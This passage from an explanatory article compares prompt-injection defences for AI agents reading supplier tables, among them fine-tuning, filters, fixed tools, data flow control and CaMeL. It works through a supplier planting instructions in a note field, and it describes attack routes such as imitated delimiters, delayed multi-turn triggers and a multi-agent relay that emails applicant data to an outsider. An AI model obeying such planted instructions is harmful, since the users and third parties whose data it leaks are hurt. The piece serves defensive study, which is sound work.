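The second premise is the strongest of the four, at least for the model's input. StruQ's program removes any text that would become a reserved token, and ASIDE's rotation isn't text. Commercial products also use reserved tokens to separate the system message, the user's message and tool output, and a well-written program prevents tool output from becoming a user message.

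But an outsider doesn't have to reproduce the mark if the model accepts an imitation, as models did with correctly escaped JSON in tests by Choi and colleagues. In StruQ's tests, near copies of its delimiters fooled an untrained model up to 96% of the time and the trained model at most 1% of the time. The attack text was simple and fixed, so the 1% may not hold for a more persuasive imitation.

Current products also mark whole messages rather than individual fields. All three lamp offers would reach the model inside one tool output, between one pair of reserved tokens, separated only by ordinary punctuation.

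### Ignoring orders without ignoring facts

Training a model to ignore instructions in data can also make it ignore the data itself. In the 2024 experiments with SEP, fine-tuning raised the average separation score of seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%. But it also lowered the share of probes they answered, among those they were supposed to answer, from 67.8% to 50.0%.

Hermon and colleagues measured whether the model still processes the planted text, and they have results for Llama 3.1 8B. Another defence, DefensiveTokens, adds a few specially trained tokens to the input.

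| Defence | Obeyed | Ignored | Processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |

The rows don't add up to 100%, because a model can both obey and process a text, and some outputs fit none of the categories.

Every defence made the model obey fewer of the planted texts and ignore more of them. DefensiveTokens and Meta-SecAlign look almost equally secure, but with DefensiveTokens the model ignored more than half of the texts. With Meta-SecAlign, it ignored about a quarter of the texts in the table above and processed more of them than it had without a defence. Its developers found a similar improvement in their own test, in which a larger version correctly reworded 78.9% of sentences phrased as commands, compared with 19.8% for the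 undefended model.

None of the 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting achieved both a low rate of obeying planted texts and a high rate of ignoring them. Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed 14.8% of the texts and ignored 32.3%. Longer reasoning made models obey the texts less often but hardly changed how often they ignored them.

Honest data often contains text that sounds like an order. Wang, Chen and colleagues point out that a filter that removed every command would empty an email listing the week's tasks. In TrustDABench, agents had to leave out rows that were truthfully marked as tests or summaries. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built helpful instructions from third parties into the tasks of *AgentDyn*, a benchmark for agents. Almost all the defences they tested either let too many attacks through or interfered with legitimate work.

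In *SecPO*, Chen and colleagues define prompt injection so that a model should never follow instructions in data. They exclude cases where the model should follow instructions that fit the user's request. This definition makes training easier, but it doesn't cover a buyer who asks the assistant to deal with any requests in the suppliers' notes.

How much text a defence should discard depends on what mistakes cost. Hermon and colleagues consider a system that can only keep or drop a suspicious passage. It should drop the passage if the probability that it is hostile exceeds

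τ = *C*fid / (*C*fid + *C*sec)

where *C*fid is the cost of losing honest text and *C*sec is the cost of obeying a hostile one. If the lamp buyer loses Cedar's true note, a hundred lamps cost 910 euros instead of 810, so *C*fid is 100 euros. If obeying a hostile note would cost 900 euros, τ is 100/1,000, and the system should drop any note with more than a 10% chance of being hostile. A translator, who has to keep every sentence, would need a much higher threshold.

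An inert field would avoid this choice, because the model could use the note without obeying it. Hermon and colleagues moved a model in that direction by training the smaller Meta-SecAlign model further to prefer processing planted text over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On document editing, a task absent from this extra training, the model processed 80.6% of the planted texts, up from 43.2%, and still obeyed fewer than 1%. This is the best evidence for the third premise, but the attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers left attacks that adapt to the model for future work.

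### Formats and wordings outside the training set

There is good evidence that some of the training transfers to tasks and attacks it did not include. Meta-SecAlign was trained on a general set of instructions with no agent tasks, but it protected agents on AgentDojo. *RAISED* (2026) describes how SecAlign++, a refinement of SecAlign, relies on the same kind of transfer because its training data contains no tool calls or tool outputs. SecPO's model also resisted kinds of attack that were not in its training, including some hidden in images.

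*Heads of Security* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a test of SecAlign in ReAct, a layout in which an agent writes out its thoughts, actions and observations as text. SecAlign's output was invalid in that layout in 90% to 95% of cases, most often because it repeated the user's tool call and stopped. An attack success rate calculated over all cases counts these outputs as failed attacks, so a model that has stopped working looks secure. When SecAlign called tools in its native format, attacks succeeded 3% to 5% of the time, compared with 16% to 26% for the undefended Llama model.

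How well this training works can also depend on when an instruction takes effect. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested planted instructions that take effect only after a later message from the user. Meta-SecAlign obeyed none of them in the first turn but 11.8% in the second, compared with 17.1% for the undefended model. Meta-SecAlign's training examples had only one turn, so they did not include conversations in which a buyer reads the lamp offers and then asks a follow-up question.

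Wording and position also change the results. Across all the models Hermon and colleagues tested, plainly worded probes succeeded 12.0% of the time, while those with the most effective attack wording succeeded 37.0% of the time. In document editing, models obeyed a probe inside the document 33.2 percentage points less often than one at the start. In translation and counting, they obeyed a probe at the end more often than one at the start. A hostile note in the middle of a long table may therefore be fairly harmless, but Cedar's note is the last field in the buyer's file.

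None of these training sets consists of spreadsheets, CSV files or database rows. A model could learn to ignore a request at the end of a recipe and still treat a short label in a workbook as an instruction for filling in the workbook. Only a test on tables could show whether the training carries over, and it would have to include honest notes as well as hostile ones.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that training cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and don't enforce a separation between them. Part of the argument is that a finite set of training examples can't cover the unlimited ways to word the same order. ASIDE may fall outside the proof because it represents data differently from instructions, but attacks on it still succeed. The proof doesn't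 quantify the remaining risk, which could in principle be too small to matter.

### How much a low success rate is worth

The defenders' best reply is that a defense need not be perfect. Three of the newest models followed none of the instructions that APEX-Harm planted in files and messages. In 252 agent tasks run by Hermon and colleagues, no attack made the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.4 call the attacker's tool. SecPO's 8.8% figure is for an attacker who gets 800 attempts per task, while Cedar fills in the supplier form once.

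These are large improvements on the models of 2024, and they make training worthwhile even without a guarantee. But at GPT-5's rate of 0.2% on AgentDojo, a company that handles a thousand hostile notes would still face about two successful attacks. Cedar could also practise on the same commercial assistant before submitting its form, which would make its single attempt more likely to succeed than the average one.

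The three models that never called an attacker's tool also ignored between 27% and 47% of the planted text. Neither that test nor APEX-Harm measured how often a seller's note changes a recommendation.

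## Keeping fields apart from instructions outside the model

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post on the agency's website, David C explains that a parameterised query works because a database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Marking the data, or training the model to put instructions first, imposes a distinction that the technology doesn't have.

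The post describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. The lamp buyer's assistant is such a deputy if it can read every offer and send email, because Cedar can do neither. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can only make a language model's confusion rarer and less harmful.

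The advice is to use rules in ordinary software, which don't depend on a model's judgment, to limit what the system can do. David C also passes on a rule of thumb, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. So while the model reads Cedar's note, it should not be able to see Birch's price or send email. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

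### What such controls cost

In their paper on DataFilter, a program that removes instructions from data, Wang and colleagues object that controls of this kind work only for a limited range of tasks and force developers to design the whole system around prompt injection. A model that resisted injection by itself would protect every product built on it without extra work for the developers.

Some supporters of outside controls concede part of this. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that fixes software bugs. Strangers write the bug reports, so a strict design keeps the reports away from the part of the agent that chooses what to do. That part then has to guess what is broken. Cedar's box of 120 lamps is a milder case of the same problem.

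Someone also has to write the rules, which let attacks through if they are too loose and block legitimate work if they are too strict. How serious these drawbacks are depends on the mechanism.

### Filtering the notes before the model reads them

DataFilter asks the least of developers. It is a small language model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, that sits between the data and the main model. With the lamp offers in JSON, it would work like this:

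1. Ordinary software parses the JSON into field names and values.
2. It gives the filter the buyer's question together with one name or value at a time.
3. The filter copies out the text, leaving out any instruction that doesn't serve the question. Ideally, it deletes Cedar's order and keeps the size of the box.
4. The software rebuilds the JSON from the filtered pieces, and the main model reads the result.

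Wang and colleagues process the pieces separately because filtering a whole JSON text sometimes produced invalid JSON. This should also prevent an instruction in Cedar's note from affecting how the filter treats Birch's note.

The filter was trained on about 19,000 general examples, with and without planted instructions. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the main model, it reduced the success rate of the most effective attack from 42.5% to 0.0%, and no attack in that test succeeded more than 1.2% of the time. The agent completed 79.4% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 81.4% without the filter. With DataSentinel, which rejects suspicious inputs instead of editing them, the agent completed only 36.6%.

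The filter needs the buyer's question as input. An earlier version that didn't receive the user's request stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but only by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction.

DataFilter is itself a language model reading hostile text, so David C's argument applies to it too. When an attacker used another model to search for wordings that worked against the whole system, attacks succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 100% without a defence. This attacker knew how the defence worked, which Wang and colleagues call unrealistic but useful as a worst case. DataFilter can stop crude instructions and adds less than 0.6 seconds per task, but it doesn't guarantee protection.

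### Fixed tools in place of free code

A second approach keeps the text away from the model altogether. Karthikeyan K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues proposed it in *InData* (2025) for confidential data such as medical records, which they worried that model-written code might leak or damage. Their model is not allowed to write code or open the file. It must answer questions using 100 fixed tools, each of which does one small thing, such as averaging a column.

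The tools can't change the original data, and they never return a table. A tool that selects rows saves them in a temporary file and gives the model only the file's name. Error messages could also leak data, so the software cuts them to 500 characters.

For the lamp offers, the model would first request the column names. It would then use one tool to select the offers in euros and another to find the lowest price among them, 910. It would do the same for the offers in dollars, multiply the lowest price, 1,080, by the exchange rate to get 972, and compare that with 910. Cedar's note would never enter the context, so no instruction or fake row in it could affect the model. The model would also lack the information about the larger box, so it would recommend Birch.

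*InData* tests whether models can work under these restrictions, using 2,063 questions about 114 CSV files. It doesn't test prompt injection. Of the 15 open models, gpt-oss-120b scored highest.

| Difficulty | Writing Python code | Using the fixed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| Medium | 98.4% | 89.2% |
| Hard | 94.0% | 69.6% |

The better models made about 16 tool calls on average to answer hard questions, and errors accumulate over a chain that long. Small changes to the column names in the questions, such as replacing an underscore with a space, lowered the score on hard questions to 61.0%.

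The comparison favours code because the researchers kept a question only if at least four of five models wrote working Python programs for it and all the working programs gave the same answer. They did not establish that the tools could answer every question. With the correct Python solution as a hint, the two best models together solved 85.1% of the hard questions using tools, so some of the others may be impossible to answer with these tools. The restriction makes almost no difference for simple questions, such as the lamp comparison without the notes.

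The tools still let some text reach the model. Some questions have a word or name as the answer, so a tool must be able to return one. The model also sees column names, which is a risk when a supplier sends a whole file and chose the names itself.

### Tracking values inside the database

A database can make finer distinctions because it can track which rows it used to produce each result, a record called provenance. If a query joins Cedar's offer *c* with the dollar rate *r*, the resulting row's provenance is *c* × *r*. If it averages the three offers *a*, *b* and *c*, the result's provenance is *a* + *b* + *c*. Multiplication means that rows contributed jointly, and addition means that each contributed separately.

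Data flow control uses provenance to decide which results a query may return. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, every table has an extra column, "sanitized", which is false for anything a user or agent has written until someone has checked it. For the offers, the paper's rule against prompt injection would be:

```
POLICY OVER offers
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

The first line applies the rule to every query that uses the offers. The second requires every row used to produce a result to be sanitized, and the third drops any result that fails. The software enforces this by rewriting the agent's query before the database runs it, so the agent can't bypass the rule.

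The rule blocks too much for the lamp buyer. Suppliers wrote all three rows, so even a query for the average price would return nothing. The buyer needs a rule that filters by column, so that prices and currencies reach the model but notes do not.

*Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) describes a rule of this kind for lenders, which cancels any credit decision whose query read a protected column, such as race or religion. The same method could stop any query that read the note column from supplying text for a prompt.

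In tests on five database systems, the rewritten queries added almost no time on average, whereas recording the full provenance of every result can make a query thousands of times slower. But the guarantee covers only one query at a time. If an agent saves the notes in a new table and reads that table later, the software has to apply the restriction to the new table too, and both papers leave this to future work.

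*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents. Its software records each tool's inputs and outputs as tables and checks every proposed action against the rules before carrying it out. In a shopping task, for instance, the product the agent puts in the cart must come from the user's order history, not from an advertisement in an email.

When an action breaks a rule, the software sends the agent a message that names the rule and a possible source for a permitted value. On the AgentDyn benchmark, this message raised the share of completed tasks by 6.5 percentage points compared with no defence, perhaps because it also brought agents back to the user's task. A general warning lowered the share by 10.5 points, and stopping the agent at the first violation lowered it by 36.2.

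With this feedback, the agent completed 61% of its tasks and no attack succeeded. None of the nine other defences tested, including DataFilter's rivals and CaMeL, combined a high rate of completed tasks with a low rate of successful attacks.

That result probably overstates how well the defense works. It comes from one model and one fixed style of attack. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a separate set of rules for each task, and the researchers checked them against the benchmark's requirements, which a company facing an unknown attacker can't do. Some AgentDyn documents contain both the attack and information that the agent needs. For those, the rules use a language model to check whether the text contains instructions, so the protection again depends on a model's judgment.

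On AgentDojo, the generated rules were too strict for one model, Kimi K2.5. They stopped every attack, but the model completed fewer tasks than it had without them. Writing good rules is most practical for work that a company repeats, such as buying lamps every month, because the company can write the rules once and refine them. An analyst who asks a different question every hour can't reuse rules this way.

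### Planning before anyone reads the notes

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, finalizes the agent's plan before any untrusted text can influence it. One language model writes the plan from the user's request and a description of the tools, without ever receiving the data. A second model, which has no tools, reads the data.

Suppose the buyer asks for the lowest price per lamp and wants the supplier's name emailed to the warehouse manager. The planning model might write this program, simplified here:

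```
offers = read_offers()
for o in offers:
    o.lamps = ask_reader("Lamps in the box? 100 if not stated.",
                         o.note, int)
    o.unit = in_euros(o.price, o.currency) / o.lamps
best = lowest(offers, "unit")
send_email(manager, best.name)
```

1. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the offers and stores them as variables. The planning model doesn't see their contents.
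2. For each offer, the reading model receives the note and returns a whole number. It should return 120 for Cedar and 100 for the others.
3. The interpreter calculates prices of 9.90, 9.10 and 8.10 euros per lamp, and selects Cedar.
4. Every variable carries a label that records where its value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their labels.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might require the address to come from the buyer, or forbid sending the firm's private price limit to a supplier.

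An instruction in Cedar's note can't add a second email, because the program is written before the reading model sees the note. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states this guarantee formally: changes to data labelled untrusted can't influence any value that tests as trusted.

The plan can still contain choices that depend on data. If the program emails one manager about large orders and another about small ones, Cedar can change a quantity to influence which manager gets the email, but it can't add a third recipient.

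*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the program starts. It works out every order in which the steps could run and tests each one against rules, such as never messaging a recipient whose name came from untrusted data. If a plan fails, the planning model receives an example of the failure and can repair the plan before any tool runs. The check allows for loops running any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

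### How well the plan holds

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap in CaMeL when several agents work together. In the demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. One agent reads the database, a second coordinates the work and a third sends messages. CaMeL protects each of them. A database row contains an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outsider.

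The first two agents keep to their plans, but the coordinating agent puts the summary, with the instruction in it, into its request to the third. The third agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, plans accordingly and emails the data out.

The multi-CaMeL defence resembles a parameterised query. One agent sends another a message and a separate set of variables, and the interpreter rejects any message that contains text from a tool. The researchers tested it on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacks per model.

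| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL in each agent | Attack success, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

None of these tests used policies on labels, so the improvement comes entirely from separating the plan from the data.

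The bottom rows support the case for training. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without an external defense, so adding CaMeL could only make it perform worse. On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

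Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that GPT-5.5's score of zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since adaptive attacks have defeated every leading model in large-scale tests. That is a good reason to keep the outside control where a single successful attack would be disastrous, such as with payments or medical records. When the task is buying lamps, losing 13 tasks in 100 may do more harm than the attacks would.

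One drawback of CaMeL is that the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers had to add a description of the output's layout to every tool. A database already has such a description, which makes CaMeL easier to use with tables than with web pages. But the description doesn't show what the notes are about. The program above would not have read Cedar's true note if the planning model hadn't included a question about the size of the box.

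### Using types and columns

Most of the lamp table doesn't need a language model. An instruction can't get through the price column if the software accepts only numbers there, and the currency can be restricted to a short list. Jacob and colleagues apply the same principle in their defence. The model that reads the data can send only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to the model that acts. No single value of these types can express an instruction, but a long list of numbers could encode a message, so they also limit how many values can be sent at once.

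In one of their three test applications, a shopping agent has to consider customer reviews. The reading model turns each review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for the review's relevance and one for how strongly it supports the product. No attack succeeded in any of the three applications. A hostile reviewer might still persuade the reading model to return a 10, but couldn't make the agent buy a different product on command.

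Type checks also reject legitimate entries, such as "910 EUR" or "on request" in a price field. The software should set these rows aside for a person to review instead of dropping them, or a supplier could lose the order because of how it entered a price.

Totals and averages are easy to protect, because a program can calculate them from typed columns and show the model only the results. Results grouped by supplier need more care, since the names are text. The software can give the model row numbers instead of names, then put the names back when it displays the answer.

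These measures work together in the lamp comparison:

| Column | What the software does | What Cedar can still do |
|---|---|---|
| name | Takes it from the supplier's login and hides it from the model | Nothing through this field |
| price | Accepts only a number | Quote a price it won't honour |
| currency | Accepts only a listed code | Name the wrong currency |
| note | Gets one whole number from a reading model | Cause a wrong number of lamps |

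The last row depends on the reading model seeing each note separately. The model then has access only to what Cedar already knows, as the rule from Willison and Bista requires. An instruction in the note can change only the number of lamps in Cedar's own box, which Cedar could misstate anyway. Text that imitates Birch's row doesn't affect Birch's price, because no model reads the two together. Both kinds of prompt injection therefore achieve no more than an ordinary lie about Cedar's offer.

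This protection disappears if the software sends all the notes to the reading model in one prompt to save money. Reading them separately takes one call per row, which costs little for three offers but a lot for a million.

### Where free text still matters

Some questions can't be answered in typed fields, because no form could have a field for every possible answer. If the buyer asks whether the notes contain anything unusual, the answer might be that Cedar's lamps are refurbished, or that Alder doesn't deliver in August.

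The safest arrangement is to show the reading model's answer directly to the buyer and not pass it to any model that can act. An instruction in Cedar's note then can't trigger an email, but it can still distort the answer, and the buyer may act on that. Summarising each note separately and displaying the original beside it would help, at least while there are few enough notes for the buyer to read.

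Agents that must act on free text are harder to protect. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes an earlier design in which the reading model normally returns only typed values, and the user has to approve any text. That brings back the weaknesses of approval prompts. The paper's own design never asks the user to approve a value. It checks even typed answers against trusted evidence before accepting them, on the view that being short doesn't make an answer safe.

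Checking against evidence is also the right response to false values, which none of the other mechanisms address by themselves. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading inputs from the attacks they defend against. A decimal type accepts an exchange rate of either 0.80 or 0.90, whichever is correct, and labeling the rate as untrusted doesn't correct it.

Provenance can help if someone writes a rule that checks it. Summers shows how a database can reject any expense claim that doesn't come from a real receipt. Similarly, the buyer's software could refuse any price in euros unless the exchange rate came from a bank's table. Cedar's rate would then have no effect on the calculation, however plausible it looked.

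Cedar is the only source for the number of lamps. The software can at least use the provenance of the 120 to print under the recommendation that the figure comes from the supplier's own note and that Birch would be cheaper if the box held only 100.
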